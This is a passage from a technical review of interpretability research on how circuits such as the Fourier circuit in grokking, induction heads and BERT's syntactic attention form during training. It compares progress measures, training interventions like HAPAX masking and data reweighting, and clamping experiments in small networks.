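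The formation claim therefore needs some care, because on this account the jump depends on both the circuit and the cleanup. Removing the memorised answers would leave the network unable to do the task if it had no circuit to rely on, and the noise would obscure the circuit's answers if the cleanup never happened. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, which suggests that the circuit is still improving and that the two processes overlap.

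Every step used the same training pairs, so a new stretch of data could not have set off the circuit and the jump separately, a possibility that is hard to exclude in language models. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each, always in the same order.

The circuit can form without a delayed jump in test performance. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the networks learned versions of the same algorithm, but test performance improved along with training performance. The delay depends on the network having few enough examples to memorise them first.

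### Choosing the frequencies with hindsight

A weakness of restricted and excluded loss is that Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network. Any frequency that is strong at the end must have grown at some point, so its growth alone is weak evidence. But choosing them this way does not guarantee that the growth began thousands of epochs before the jump, so the main finding still holds.

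Because the frequencies are chosen in hindsight, restricted loss would exclude as noise any other frequency that helped the network for a while and then faded. Something similar happens in language models, where Xu found that some of the strongest early induction heads later stopped doing induction.

The measures are also hard to use during training, because each new run settles on its own frequencies. To get around this, Nanda and colleagues compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the highest value. This needs no information from the end of training, and they report that the curves look broadly similar. A researcher would still have to know in advance that the network would use a Fourier algorithm.

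Neither version predicts when test performance will jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell how much hidden progress must happen first.

### Smooth progress without a cause

A quantity can also rise smoothly before a jump without having anything to do with it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a progress measure as a function of the weights and the training step from which one can tell whether a given phenomenon has occurred. Within a single run, the step number meets this definition, since grokking has occurred if the number is above about 10,000. The step number rises smoothly but does not cause grokking. This is why Nanda and colleagues' requirement of a causal link matters, and why they needed ablations as evidence for that link.

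A measure that gives early warning on one task may give almost none on another. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to detect whether two whole numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). In one run, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data at epoch 375 but took more than 9,000 further epochs to reach 95 per cent on the test data.

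Lin and Wang adapted several existing progress measures to this task. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The distance the weights had moved, a measure like the one from the sparse parity work, levelled off early in training, and another measure changed only at about the same time as test loss. So grokking does not always come with the long warning that restricted loss gave in modular addition, or at least these measures cannot always detect it.

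### Parts that hold each other back

Restricted loss measures the Fourier circuit as a whole, but the circuit's embedding, multiplications and output weights are of little use until all of them work. Singh and colleagues argue that progress measures are poorly suited to separating such interdependent parts. They accept that an ablation gives causal evidence about one checkpoint, but they call a series of ablations across checkpoints correlational evidence about learning, because the part being measured may not be the one that determines how quickly the others develop.

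They illustrate this with a toy model that has to learn three vectors whose product matches a target. A simpler version has three numbers, a, b and c, and a loss of ½(1 − abc)², with 1 as the final value of each. Training then changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc.

The rate is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1 and about 0.22 when all three are 0.5. Learning therefore starts very slowly and speeds up, so the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. If someone holds b and c at 1 from the start, the rate becomes 1 − a. This is 0.9 when a is 0.1 and declines steadily from there, so the loss has no plateau.

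Suppose a researcher wants a progress measure for a. They take checkpoints from an ordinary run, set b and c to 1 in each, and calculate the loss. The curve still has a plateau and a drop, because a developed slowly while b and c were small. It correctly shows when a was learned, but it makes abrupt learning look like a property of a itself, when the small values of b and c had slowed a down.

Singh and colleagues saw the same thing in their image-labelling network. At each checkpoint, they replaced part of the induction circuit with a perfect version and measured the loss. This correctly showed that the network learns to copy a label before it learns a larger group of steps that includes copying, but both loss curves dropped suddenly. To find that copying develops smoothly on its own, the researchers had to fix the other parts throughout training.

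Nanda and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains many phase changes. They trained a two-layer transformer on random tokens in which one stretch was repeated. A previous-token head is useless by itself on such data, because the previous token gives no information about the next one. An induction circuit still formed, with a sharp drop in the loss. They speculate that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of both of the circuit's heads, which are slightly useful together, and that each head develops faster as the other improves.

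Restricted loss can therefore show when the Fourier circuit as a whole became useful, but not which part delayed it. It takes less compute than holding parts of the circuit fixed during training, which requires training the network again with about three times the compute per step. Singh and colleagues point out that a progress measure needs only saved checkpoints, so researchers can use it even when a model's developers have not released the training data.

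### Measures that do not require a known circuit

Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking. Grokking is also an easy setting, because a single circuit solves the whole task. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work to understand that circuit, and they thought larger models would probably require task-independent measures.

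Gu and colleagues wanted something simpler to compute than a Fourier transform. Their measure is the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers,

MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i+1) − φ(i)‖,

where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and the last number counts as a neighbour of the first. They report that it changes almost exactly as test loss does. That makes it a convenient substitute for test loss, but it also means that it gives little advance warning.

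It is also unclear what the measure detects. The Fourier circuit does not need neighbouring numbers to have similar embeddings. At frequency 52, for example, each number is nearly half a turn from the next. Shrinking all the embeddings by half would halve the measure without changing their arrangement, so a fall could partly reflect weight decay. The measure requires no knowledge of the circuit, but it only works for tasks whose inputs have neighbours.

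Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) came closer to a general method in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They divided a network into its final layer, which they called the readout, and the earlier layers, which produce a vector for each example. They then measured how well those vectors separate examples with different labels.

Their main measure is the critical dimension. They randomly compress the vectors into fewer and fewer dimensions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the labels. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which the boundaries separate the labels at least half the time. A low value means the network has separated the labels so well that they can still be told apart after the vectors are compressed to a few dimensions.

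Chou and colleagues tracked this measure in networks that grokked modular addition, sparse parity and combining permutations (reorderings of five items). In every case, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and the network, 20 to 80 per cent of the fall on the training data came before the rise, but only 5 to 50 per cent of the fall on the test data. Gradual improvement before the rise is therefore not limited to the Fourier circuit, though at the low end of the test-data range there was little of it.

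The result for test data seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the circuit had largely formed before the jump, but the two measures cover different things. Restricted loss depends only on the key frequencies, whereas the critical dimension depends on the whole vector, including whatever the network uses to memorise its training data. Removing the memorised answers could therefore lower the critical dimension late in training even if the circuit had formed long before.

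Chou and colleagues also found that before the jump, updates to the readout favoured the training examples over the test examples. This imbalance was largest after training accuracy reached 100 per cent, and faded as the networks grokked. It was much smaller in similar networks that did not grok. This fits the idea that a network can already have useful information about unseen examples while its output still depends too heavily on what it has memorised.

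A general measure can also be used when the circuit is unknown. Researchers had earlier produced grokking in a network that recognises handwritten digits by multiplying its starting weights by more than four and training it on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The accuracy curves resembled those for modular addition, but Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension rose during the plateau. A new readout fitted to the same vectors also did worse as training went on, so the network's internal representation was deteriorating while test accuracy stayed flat. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and these warning signs disappeared.

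The critical dimension can show that a network is separating the labels better, but because the measure is so general, it does not identify the circuit responsible. It also involves no ablation, so even at a single checkpoint it cannot show that the network uses the improved representation to produce its answers.

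## Changing circuit formation while a language model trains

A progress measure tracks a circuit during training without altering that training. Researchers have also changed how language models train by modifying the architecture, penalising an attention pattern, leaving some tokens out of the loss, and adding or reweighting data. All of these methods change more than the circuit, so their side effects matter as much as their results.

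### Letting one layer do the work of two

In an ordinary transformer, an induction head relies on an earlier layer for information about previous tokens. Olsson and colleagues built that information into every head's keys instead. In their "smeared key" models, head h replaces its key at position j with

σ(α_h) × k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) × k_{j−1},

where α_h is a number that training adjusts and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. At σ(α_h) = 1 the head is an ordinary one. At 0, each position has the key of the token before it. The key at "Dursley" then encodes "Mrs", so a head at the second "Mrs" can find "Dursley" without help from another layer. The values are not smeared, so the head still copies "Dursley".

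If induction heads cause the jump in the token-loss difference, one-layer smeared models should show it, and deeper smeared models might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues compared smeared models with ordinary ones of the same depth. Ordinary one-layer models gain little from distant text, but the smeared ones gained much more, and smeared models with two or more layers improved earlier than usual.

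This tests the formation claim and is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed the circuit's formation and the capability changed with it. The one-layer result also weakens an alternative explanation the researchers raised, that the model learns at this point to coordinate heads in different layers. A one-layer model has no heads in different layers, so the jump cannot require that skill.

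However, smearing makes other things easier too, because any head can now use two neighbouring tokens to decide where to attend. A head could look for surnames by attending to whatever follows "Mr" or "Mrs", or distinguish the "bank" in "river bank" from the one in "savings bank". Where a word is split into several tokens, it could recognise the second piece by the first. All of this could help a model use distant text without induction. So smearing may affect the token-loss difference without going through induction heads, which a good intervention must not do. Smearing also only helps the circuit to form, so it can't show that deeper models would have missed the jump without the circuit.

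Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change had less effect. They interpret it as showing that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models may use other mechanisms as well.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) blocked a structure from forming in BERT, a Google language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another may link it to the verb. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. It is looser than a circuit, because it is a pattern of attention across many heads and nobody has worked out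 the full computation.

To measure it, they picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often those heads' strongest attention fell on the right word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, the patients respect "themselves" in the acceptable sentence and "himself" in the unacceptable one. The model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

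In ordinary training, the loss falls steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rises sharply at the start of this fall and then levels off, and BLiMP accuracy begins its main rise only after that. This order appeared with all three random seeds, and both changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues measured them with continuous scores instead of accuracies.

Across 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, however, those with stronger syntactic attention had neither better grammar nor lower loss. Anyone relying on that comparison would have concluded that syntactic attention was irrelevant.

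Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ × Σ_i Σ_{j in D(i)} γ(i, j).

L_MLM is BERT's usual loss on the hidden words, and D(i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, as labelled by an automatic parser. The score γ(i, j) takes the largest attention weight that any head in any layer places on j from i, and adds the largest from i's side as seen from j:

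γ(i, j) = max α_ij + max α_ji.

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
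| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

When suppression lasted throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later break in grammatical ability clearly appeared. At 300,000 steps, the gap in grammatical ability between the ordinary and suppressed models is large but noisy, with standard errors of 5 points for each. The suppressed models still had some grammatical ability, since they stayed above 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a suppressed model eventually learns other ways to represent some of the necessary information.

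The promoted models had even higher loss than the suppressed models, yet their accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar, was normal. General damage to BERT from the penalty therefore does not by itself explain the suppressed models' low BLiMP accuracy.

The promoted models may also explain why the 25 seeds showed no correlation. Their grammar began to improve before syntactic attention had levelled off, so Chen and colleagues propose that the structure only has to reach some threshold. If all 25 models were well past it, the remaining differences in structure would not affect their grammar, and comparing the finished models would not show whether the structure was needed.

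A stronger objection is that the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because a word's grammatical partners are often right next to it. Attention did depend less on distance in the suppressed models, so some of the damage to grammar may come from losing track of local word order. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate this effect from the loss of syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause might be something closely associated with syntactic attention. In support of the link, they note that when they changed when the structure appeared, by varying how long they suppressed it, the break in grammatical ability still came after it.

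### Why a short delay helped

The suppressed models' loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, before the ordinary models' loss did. Chen and colleagues think the suppressed models were learning a competing strategy that relies on distant words. They masked a word in passages of different lengths and found that the suppressed models improved first on the longest passages and only later on shorter ones.

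This led them to try using a penalty to suppress syntactic attention only at the start of training. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower than in ordinary training. This advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The results depended heavily on when they removed the penalty. Removing it during the early drop in the loss gave the worst models, and after longer suppression the sharp rise in syntactic attention never occurred.

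The full suppression experiment supports the prerequisite claim for the 300,000 steps that the researchers examined, but it does not show whether the model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar or only to apply it. A model trained to avoid syntactic attention also avoids it when tested, so either explanation could account for its failure.

### Taking away the reward for induction

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) examines whether few-shot learning needs the phase change in which induction heads form. Its method, HAPAX, changes which tokens count towards the loss but leaves the architecture and the text unchanged. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

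A token is left out if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the current text. If U is the set of remaining positions, the loss is

L = −(1/|U|) × Σ_{t in U} log p(x_t | all earlier tokens).

When "Mrs Dursley" appears a second time, "Dursley" is still part of the model's input, but the training loss excludes the model's prediction of it. The loss still includes repeated words that follow a new word, because induction could not have predicted them.

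This mask removes the reward for copying and also makes training discourage it. If the text moves from "Mrs Dursley" to "Mrs Potter", "Potter" counts toward the loss, and the induction rule wrongly predicts "Dursley" there. Whenever the rule makes a prediction at a token that counts, the prediction is wrong. The researchers also observed that the model became less and less accurate at repeating passages of natural text, which fits this explanation.

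Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion weights, for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, using the Pythia settings. The mask removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. They tested copying with repeated strings of 25 random tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's.

Masking almost a third of the tokens could harm any ability, so they also trained a model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, the three models compared as follows.

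| Model | Accuracy on repeated random tokens (%) | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 2.67 |
| Same number of tokens masked at random | 93.5 | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3 | 3.76 |

The choice of tokens, rather than their number, therefore caused almost all of the loss of copying. The control run covered the phase change but stopped at step 5,000, before the rest of training. The HAPAX model's copying had partly recovered by the end of training.

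Induction heads also formed differently in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads abruptly reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8, while only one head in the HAPAX model reached that level, and its rise took about 1,800 steps.

### Few-shot learning without the phase change

The main test used 34 tasks meant to require answers that the model cannot copy from the prompt. For example, a prompt might give five countries with their capitals and then a sixth country. But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested each task again, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

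| Type of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

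The HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary model overall, and better when the correct answer was kept out of the prompt. The second result somewhat overstates its advantage, because copying an answer from such a prompt is always wrong. In a task with two labels, such as positive and negative, all five examples must then show the wrong label. The ordinary model's accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent under this rule, which reflects its tendency to copy labels more than its ability to learn tasks.

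The cleanest comparisons are on translation and on tasks about word forms and meanings, because the answer is rarely in the examples and excluding it hardly changes the scores. The HAPAX model did better on both kinds of task. Both models had very low accuracy on translation, so the word tasks are more informative.

In the main run, both models began to acquire these abilities at similar points in training. In two further pairs of runs, which give more precise dates, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000 and then rose in both models together. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600. So even in ordinary training, the ability to produce new answers from examples mostly came after the phase change, and removing the phase change did not noticeably delay it.

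### What the token-loss difference was measuring

The ordinary 1-billion-weight model showed the familiar jump in the token-loss difference, but the HAPAX model's difference got worse during training. In the two extra HAPAX runs, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that the 500th token was harder to predict than the 50th. This makes sense because more pairs have already occurred by the 500th token, and these models had learned not to expect repeats.

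Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and its scores were statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump on which Olsson and colleagues based Argument 1 therefore reflected a real change in what the model could predict, but mainly in what it could predict by copying.

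HAPAX does not isolate the circuit's role in copying. The mask removed the training signal for predicting repeated pairs by any means, so copying might have suffered even if induction heads were not the only way to do it. This ambiguity matters much less for the tasks with new answers, because the HAPAX model learned those even though the mask had removed more than the circuit.

### How much of the circuit was left

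The HAPAX models still had some induction heads, but many of these no longer worked in the usual way. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that induction would copy, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues wanted to know why a head would attend in this way without a reward for copying. They took an early layer's output, which carried information about previous tokens, from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same network with its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training. Random weights can evidently give a head a slight tendency towards induction. Previous-token heads are useful for other jobs, such as recognising words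 that are split into several tokens, so they may form even without a reward for copying and bring that tendency out.

The result counts against the formation claim for few-shot tasks with new answers, because accuracy rose at about the usual time without the phase change. It also refutes the version of the prerequisite claim that interested Şahin and colleagues, that a sudden burst of strong induction heads has to come first. It does not show that a model could learn these tasks with no induction heads. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and mattered for the tasks, so they do not need that burst either, though a few of them could have formed from weak induction heads.

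A stricter version of the mask also covered pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space in front, which raised the share of masked tokens to 52.5 per cent. Copying accuracy was 89 per cent lower than in the ordinary model, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 per cent, or 12.8 per cent with the answer kept out. Şahin and colleagues point out that such a heavy mask also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. That is plausible, especially as this model was the best of the three at translation. But their random-masking control matched only the lighter mask, so they cannot tell how much of the fall came from losing more than half the tokens and how much came from losing more of the induction circuit.

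There are also few training runs, with only one seed per condition for the main results. The two extra pairs used different hardware and a different number format, and showed the same general pattern. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, which scored 23.0 per cent with ordinary training and 25.2 per cent with HAPAX. The margins of error of about half a point on the overall averages reflect the choice of test questions, not how much results would vary if the models were trained again.

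### Turning the training signal up as well as down

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, varied the same kind of signal in both directions. They used the two-layer, 3-million-weight model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. Their method starts by estimating how a little extra weight on a given training token would change the freedom of each head's weights to vary without raising the loss. If the rows of a matrix χ stand for heads and the columns for tokens, a small change dh in the token weights changes the heads' scores by

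dμ = χ dh.

To produce a desired change in the heads, they solve the equation for dh. One of the main patterns in the matrix links the induction circuit to sequences that repeat, so for this circuit the solution is to change the weight on the tokens in those sequences.

Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores than with the normal multiplier of 1, and previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Models trained with a multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with 4 often had three.

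The experiment used four settings with several seeds each, so it is good evidence that repeated sequences in the data cause the circuit to form. It does not directly test any of the three claims about what the circuit causes. Repetition is also a possible shared cause of circuit formation and the loss change, and changing the weight on repeated tokens would affect simpler ways of reusing earlier words too.

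Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, worked out more exactly what kind of repetition is needed. They trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text and varied two quantities. Frequency is how often the text returns to a token A after an earlier A B. Reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the numbers the other way round, although repeated pairs are equally common in both cases (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The boundary between the models that formed induction heads and those that did not lay close to

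reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

This helps explain why HAPAX works so well, since repeated pairs have zero reliability among the tokens that count towards its loss.

Aoyama and colleagues also found that they could predict when induction heads form in ordinary text. If each training step uses B sequences of C tokens, the heads begin to form after about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. Doubling the number of sequences per step therefore delays them by about 55 per cent in tokens, though they arrive after fewer steps. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Models of different sizes that share these settings should form induction heads at about the same token count, which is another reason not to treat them as independent trials.

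The formula also suggests that researchers could change when the circuit forms by changing the batch size, while keeping the text and architecture the same. Batch size affects other parts of training too, so this would not be a clean intervention. Aoyama and colleagues note that earlier work found a similar effect of batch size on the emergence of syntactic attention. They did not test whether models whose induction heads form earlier end up better or worse at in-context learning.

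### Stronger induction heads, no better few-shot learning

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to improve few-shot learning by training models to copy. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts snippets into the training data, each made of 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of a snippet appearing before each natural text falls steadily from 50 per cent at the start of training to zero at the end. In a second version, the second half of the snippet ran backwards, and in a third, its direction was random. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and used the same amount of computation for all versions of a given size.

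At the two smaller sizes, models trained with the snippets had slightly more induction heads, and these were in earlier layers. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had higher peaks in early layers and more heads with some induction activity, 12 against 6 for the model trained with forward snippets. Sabry and Belz's summary of the effect as a reliable increase in induction activity therefore does not fit their largest models. They measured the heads only at the end of training, so these results do not show when the heads formed.

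The snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks, where the best Bi-Induct version at each size scored within 0.3 points of the natural-text model. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the models performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion weights.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models of this shape, and measured the effect on the simpler tasks. The table compares natural text with forward snippets. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

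| Model size and training data | Perplexity on natural text | Change in score without top induction heads | Change in score without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion, natural text | 21.8 | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion, with snippets | 25.8 | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion, natural text | 16.0 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion, with snippets | 17.9 | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion, natural text | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
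| 1 billion, with snippets | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing the induction heads did the most damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few heads that the model depends on, whereas the snippets produce extra heads that can replace one another. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the first column of changes suggests. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17 per cent, so these numbers are noisy. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads also reverses the order at 0.5 billion weights, where the net loss is 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 with snippets. Finally, removing one head per layer cannot show what a group of redundant heads does together.

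Bi-Induct tests whether more induction activity brings more few-shot ability, which is a weaker idea than the prerequisite claim. It gives little support to that idea, at least for models that would form induction heads anyway. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them predicted natural text worse at every size. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that this disadvantage could have cancelled out a small benefit from stronger induction heads.

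### Why syntax and copying came out differently

Suppressing syntactic attention damaged BERT's grammar, while suppressing induction heads left most few-shot learning intact. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of tests. To choose between "themselves" and "himself", a model must connect the pronoun with the word it refers back to, and syntactic attention provides connections of this general kind. Copying is just as close to what induction heads do, and HAPAX impaired it badly, cutting accuracy at picking out the first of three words in a list from 94.9 to 19.1 per cent. Supplying the capital of a new country is much further from what induction heads do.

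BERT gave a similar result on tasks less directly tied to grammar. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) their models on GLUE, a set of broader language-understanding tasks. At 300,000 steps, the models with syntactic attention suppressed averaged 73 per cent on GLUE and the ordinary models 74, although the gap in grammar was still wide. Fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage, so the comparison with HAPAX is only rough.

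The method of suppression also matters. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried a method close to Chen and colleagues', adding a term to the loss that penalised prefix-matching attention. When they applied the penalty to random strings, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those strings but kept using it in natural text. Applying it to the training text lowered prefix-matching scores, but the model could still copy because its heads had begun to read the same information from a neighbouring position. The researchers also tried resetting any head whose score rose above 0.3, and a model with 160 million weights then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

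As long as training rewarded copying, the models learned another way to do it. BERT's training also kept rewarding grammar, but BERT learned only a partial substitute for syntactic attention. The penalty on that attention covered every head and both directions between two related words, so BERT could not avoid it by reversing the direction of attention. Information could still have travelled through a third word, but that is presumably harder to learn than shifting attention by one position.

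The two results also differ in how easily new evidence could overturn them. Şahin and colleagues trained models that learned the few-shot tasks without the usual phase change, and no later experiment can undo that. The models in Chen and colleagues' study failed to learn normal grammar within 300,000 steps, but a longer run, a larger model or a different penalty might still succeed.

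## Controlling the parts of an induction circuit in small models

When researchers intervene on the training of a language model, they nearly always change something besides the circuit. They can be more precise with a small network and an artificial task, because they know what each part of an induction circuit should do on every prompt. This lets them supply a working version of one part from the first training step and see how the rest develops.

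### Why the parts appear together

In the toy model that Singh and colleagues use to explain sudden learning, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and each of the three numbers grows at the rate

(1 − abc) × (the product of the other two).

Suppose all three start at 0.01, so each initially grows at a rate of only 0.0001. While the product is tiny, their common value x grows at a rate of about x², so it takes about 1/0.01, or 100, units of time to become large. Fixing c at 1 raises the rate for a and b to about x, so they grow exponentially and take about ln(1/0.01), or roughly 5, units. With b and c both fixed at 1, a grows quickly from the start, without a plateau.

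| Numbers free to change | Growth rate of each at the start | Time for the loss to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0001 | 99 |
| Two | 0.01 | 4.2 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.3 |

With all three free, the loss is still above 90 per cent of its starting value after 97 units, but it is below 10 per cent about two units later.

The same pattern holds in some real networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) derived it for networks without nonlinearities, where the length of the plateau depends on the number of layers. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended it to fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities. They proved that the plateau's length depends on the number of layers that start with small weights, not the total number. If r layers start at a small scale ε, the length of the first plateau does not depend on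 ε when r is 1, grows as log(1/ε) when r is 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Their proof does not cover attention layers, so it supports the toy model only by analogy.

Each number's growth depends on the others, so all three rise at once and we can't rank them by when they rise. If a starts at 0.02 while b and c still start at 0.01, the plateau becomes about a quarter shorter. Yet when b and c reach 0.5, a is at 0.5003, so someone looking at a plot of the three curves could not tell which number had shortened the plateau.

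### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

Singh and colleagues applied this idea to their two-layer image-labelling network. Its standard task uses 50 kinds of handwritten character and five labels, two of which appear in each prompt. In ordinary training, the network soon reaches 50 per cent accuracy by learning to guess between the two labels in the prompt. The loss then stays flat for a while and drops suddenly as induction heads form.

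The researchers divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content to the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the vectors it receives.
4. It matches the query to the key that represents the same character.
5. It copies the label it finds to the output.

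They then trained the network with some of these computations "clamped", meaning they replaced the relevant attention patterns or outputs with those of a perfect version at every training step, so that only the remaining computations had to develop. They kept one second-layer head, Head 3, as the induction head under study.

As an alternative to clamping activations, Singh and colleagues transplanted the weights of a trained first layer and froze them. The second layer learned much faster when the transplanted weights came from a run with the same random start. Two trained networks can perform the same computation but store the results in different directions of the shared vector, and a new second layer has to learn which directions to read from. Clamping the activations largely avoids this problem.

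| Clamped | Left to develop | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | The first layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
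| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth fall |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | A smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude from these curves that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it, a second subcircuit matches queries to keys in the induction head, and a third copies the label to the output. The third was the main surprise, because researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on how the head finds the right position.

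Researchers often track previous-token attention as a sign that an induction circuit is forming. Yet supplying perfect previous-token attention from the start of training barely changed the loss curve, so its absence did not keep the loss high. This matters for arguments from timing because a measure can rise at the same time as a capability, and even belong to the circuit responsible, without being the part whose absence delayed that capability.

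Supplying the whole matching operation, by contrast, removed the plateau. Singh and colleagues also supplied it at different strengths. At a strength of 0.4, for example, the clamped head gave 0.7 of its attention to the right label and 0.3 to the wrong one. As they lowered the strength towards zero, the loss curve changed from a quick, smooth fall to a slower one and finally to the usual plateau and drop. This graded response is good evidence for the formation claim in this network, because the loss fell earlier when the researchers supplied part of the circuit earlier.

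Clamping can affect more than the part being clamped. To clamp the first layer, the researchers kept its output separate from the original input, whereas an ordinary network adds the two together. They acknowledge that this makes the remaining task slightly easier. Clamping can also interfere with other functions. When they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, the model learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

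### More classes delay matching, more labels delay copying

Increasing either the number of classes (kinds of character) or the number of labels delays the drop in the loss. The two delays look alike in an ordinary loss curve. To find out whether they have the same cause, Singh and colleagues varied each number while clamping two of the three subcircuits.

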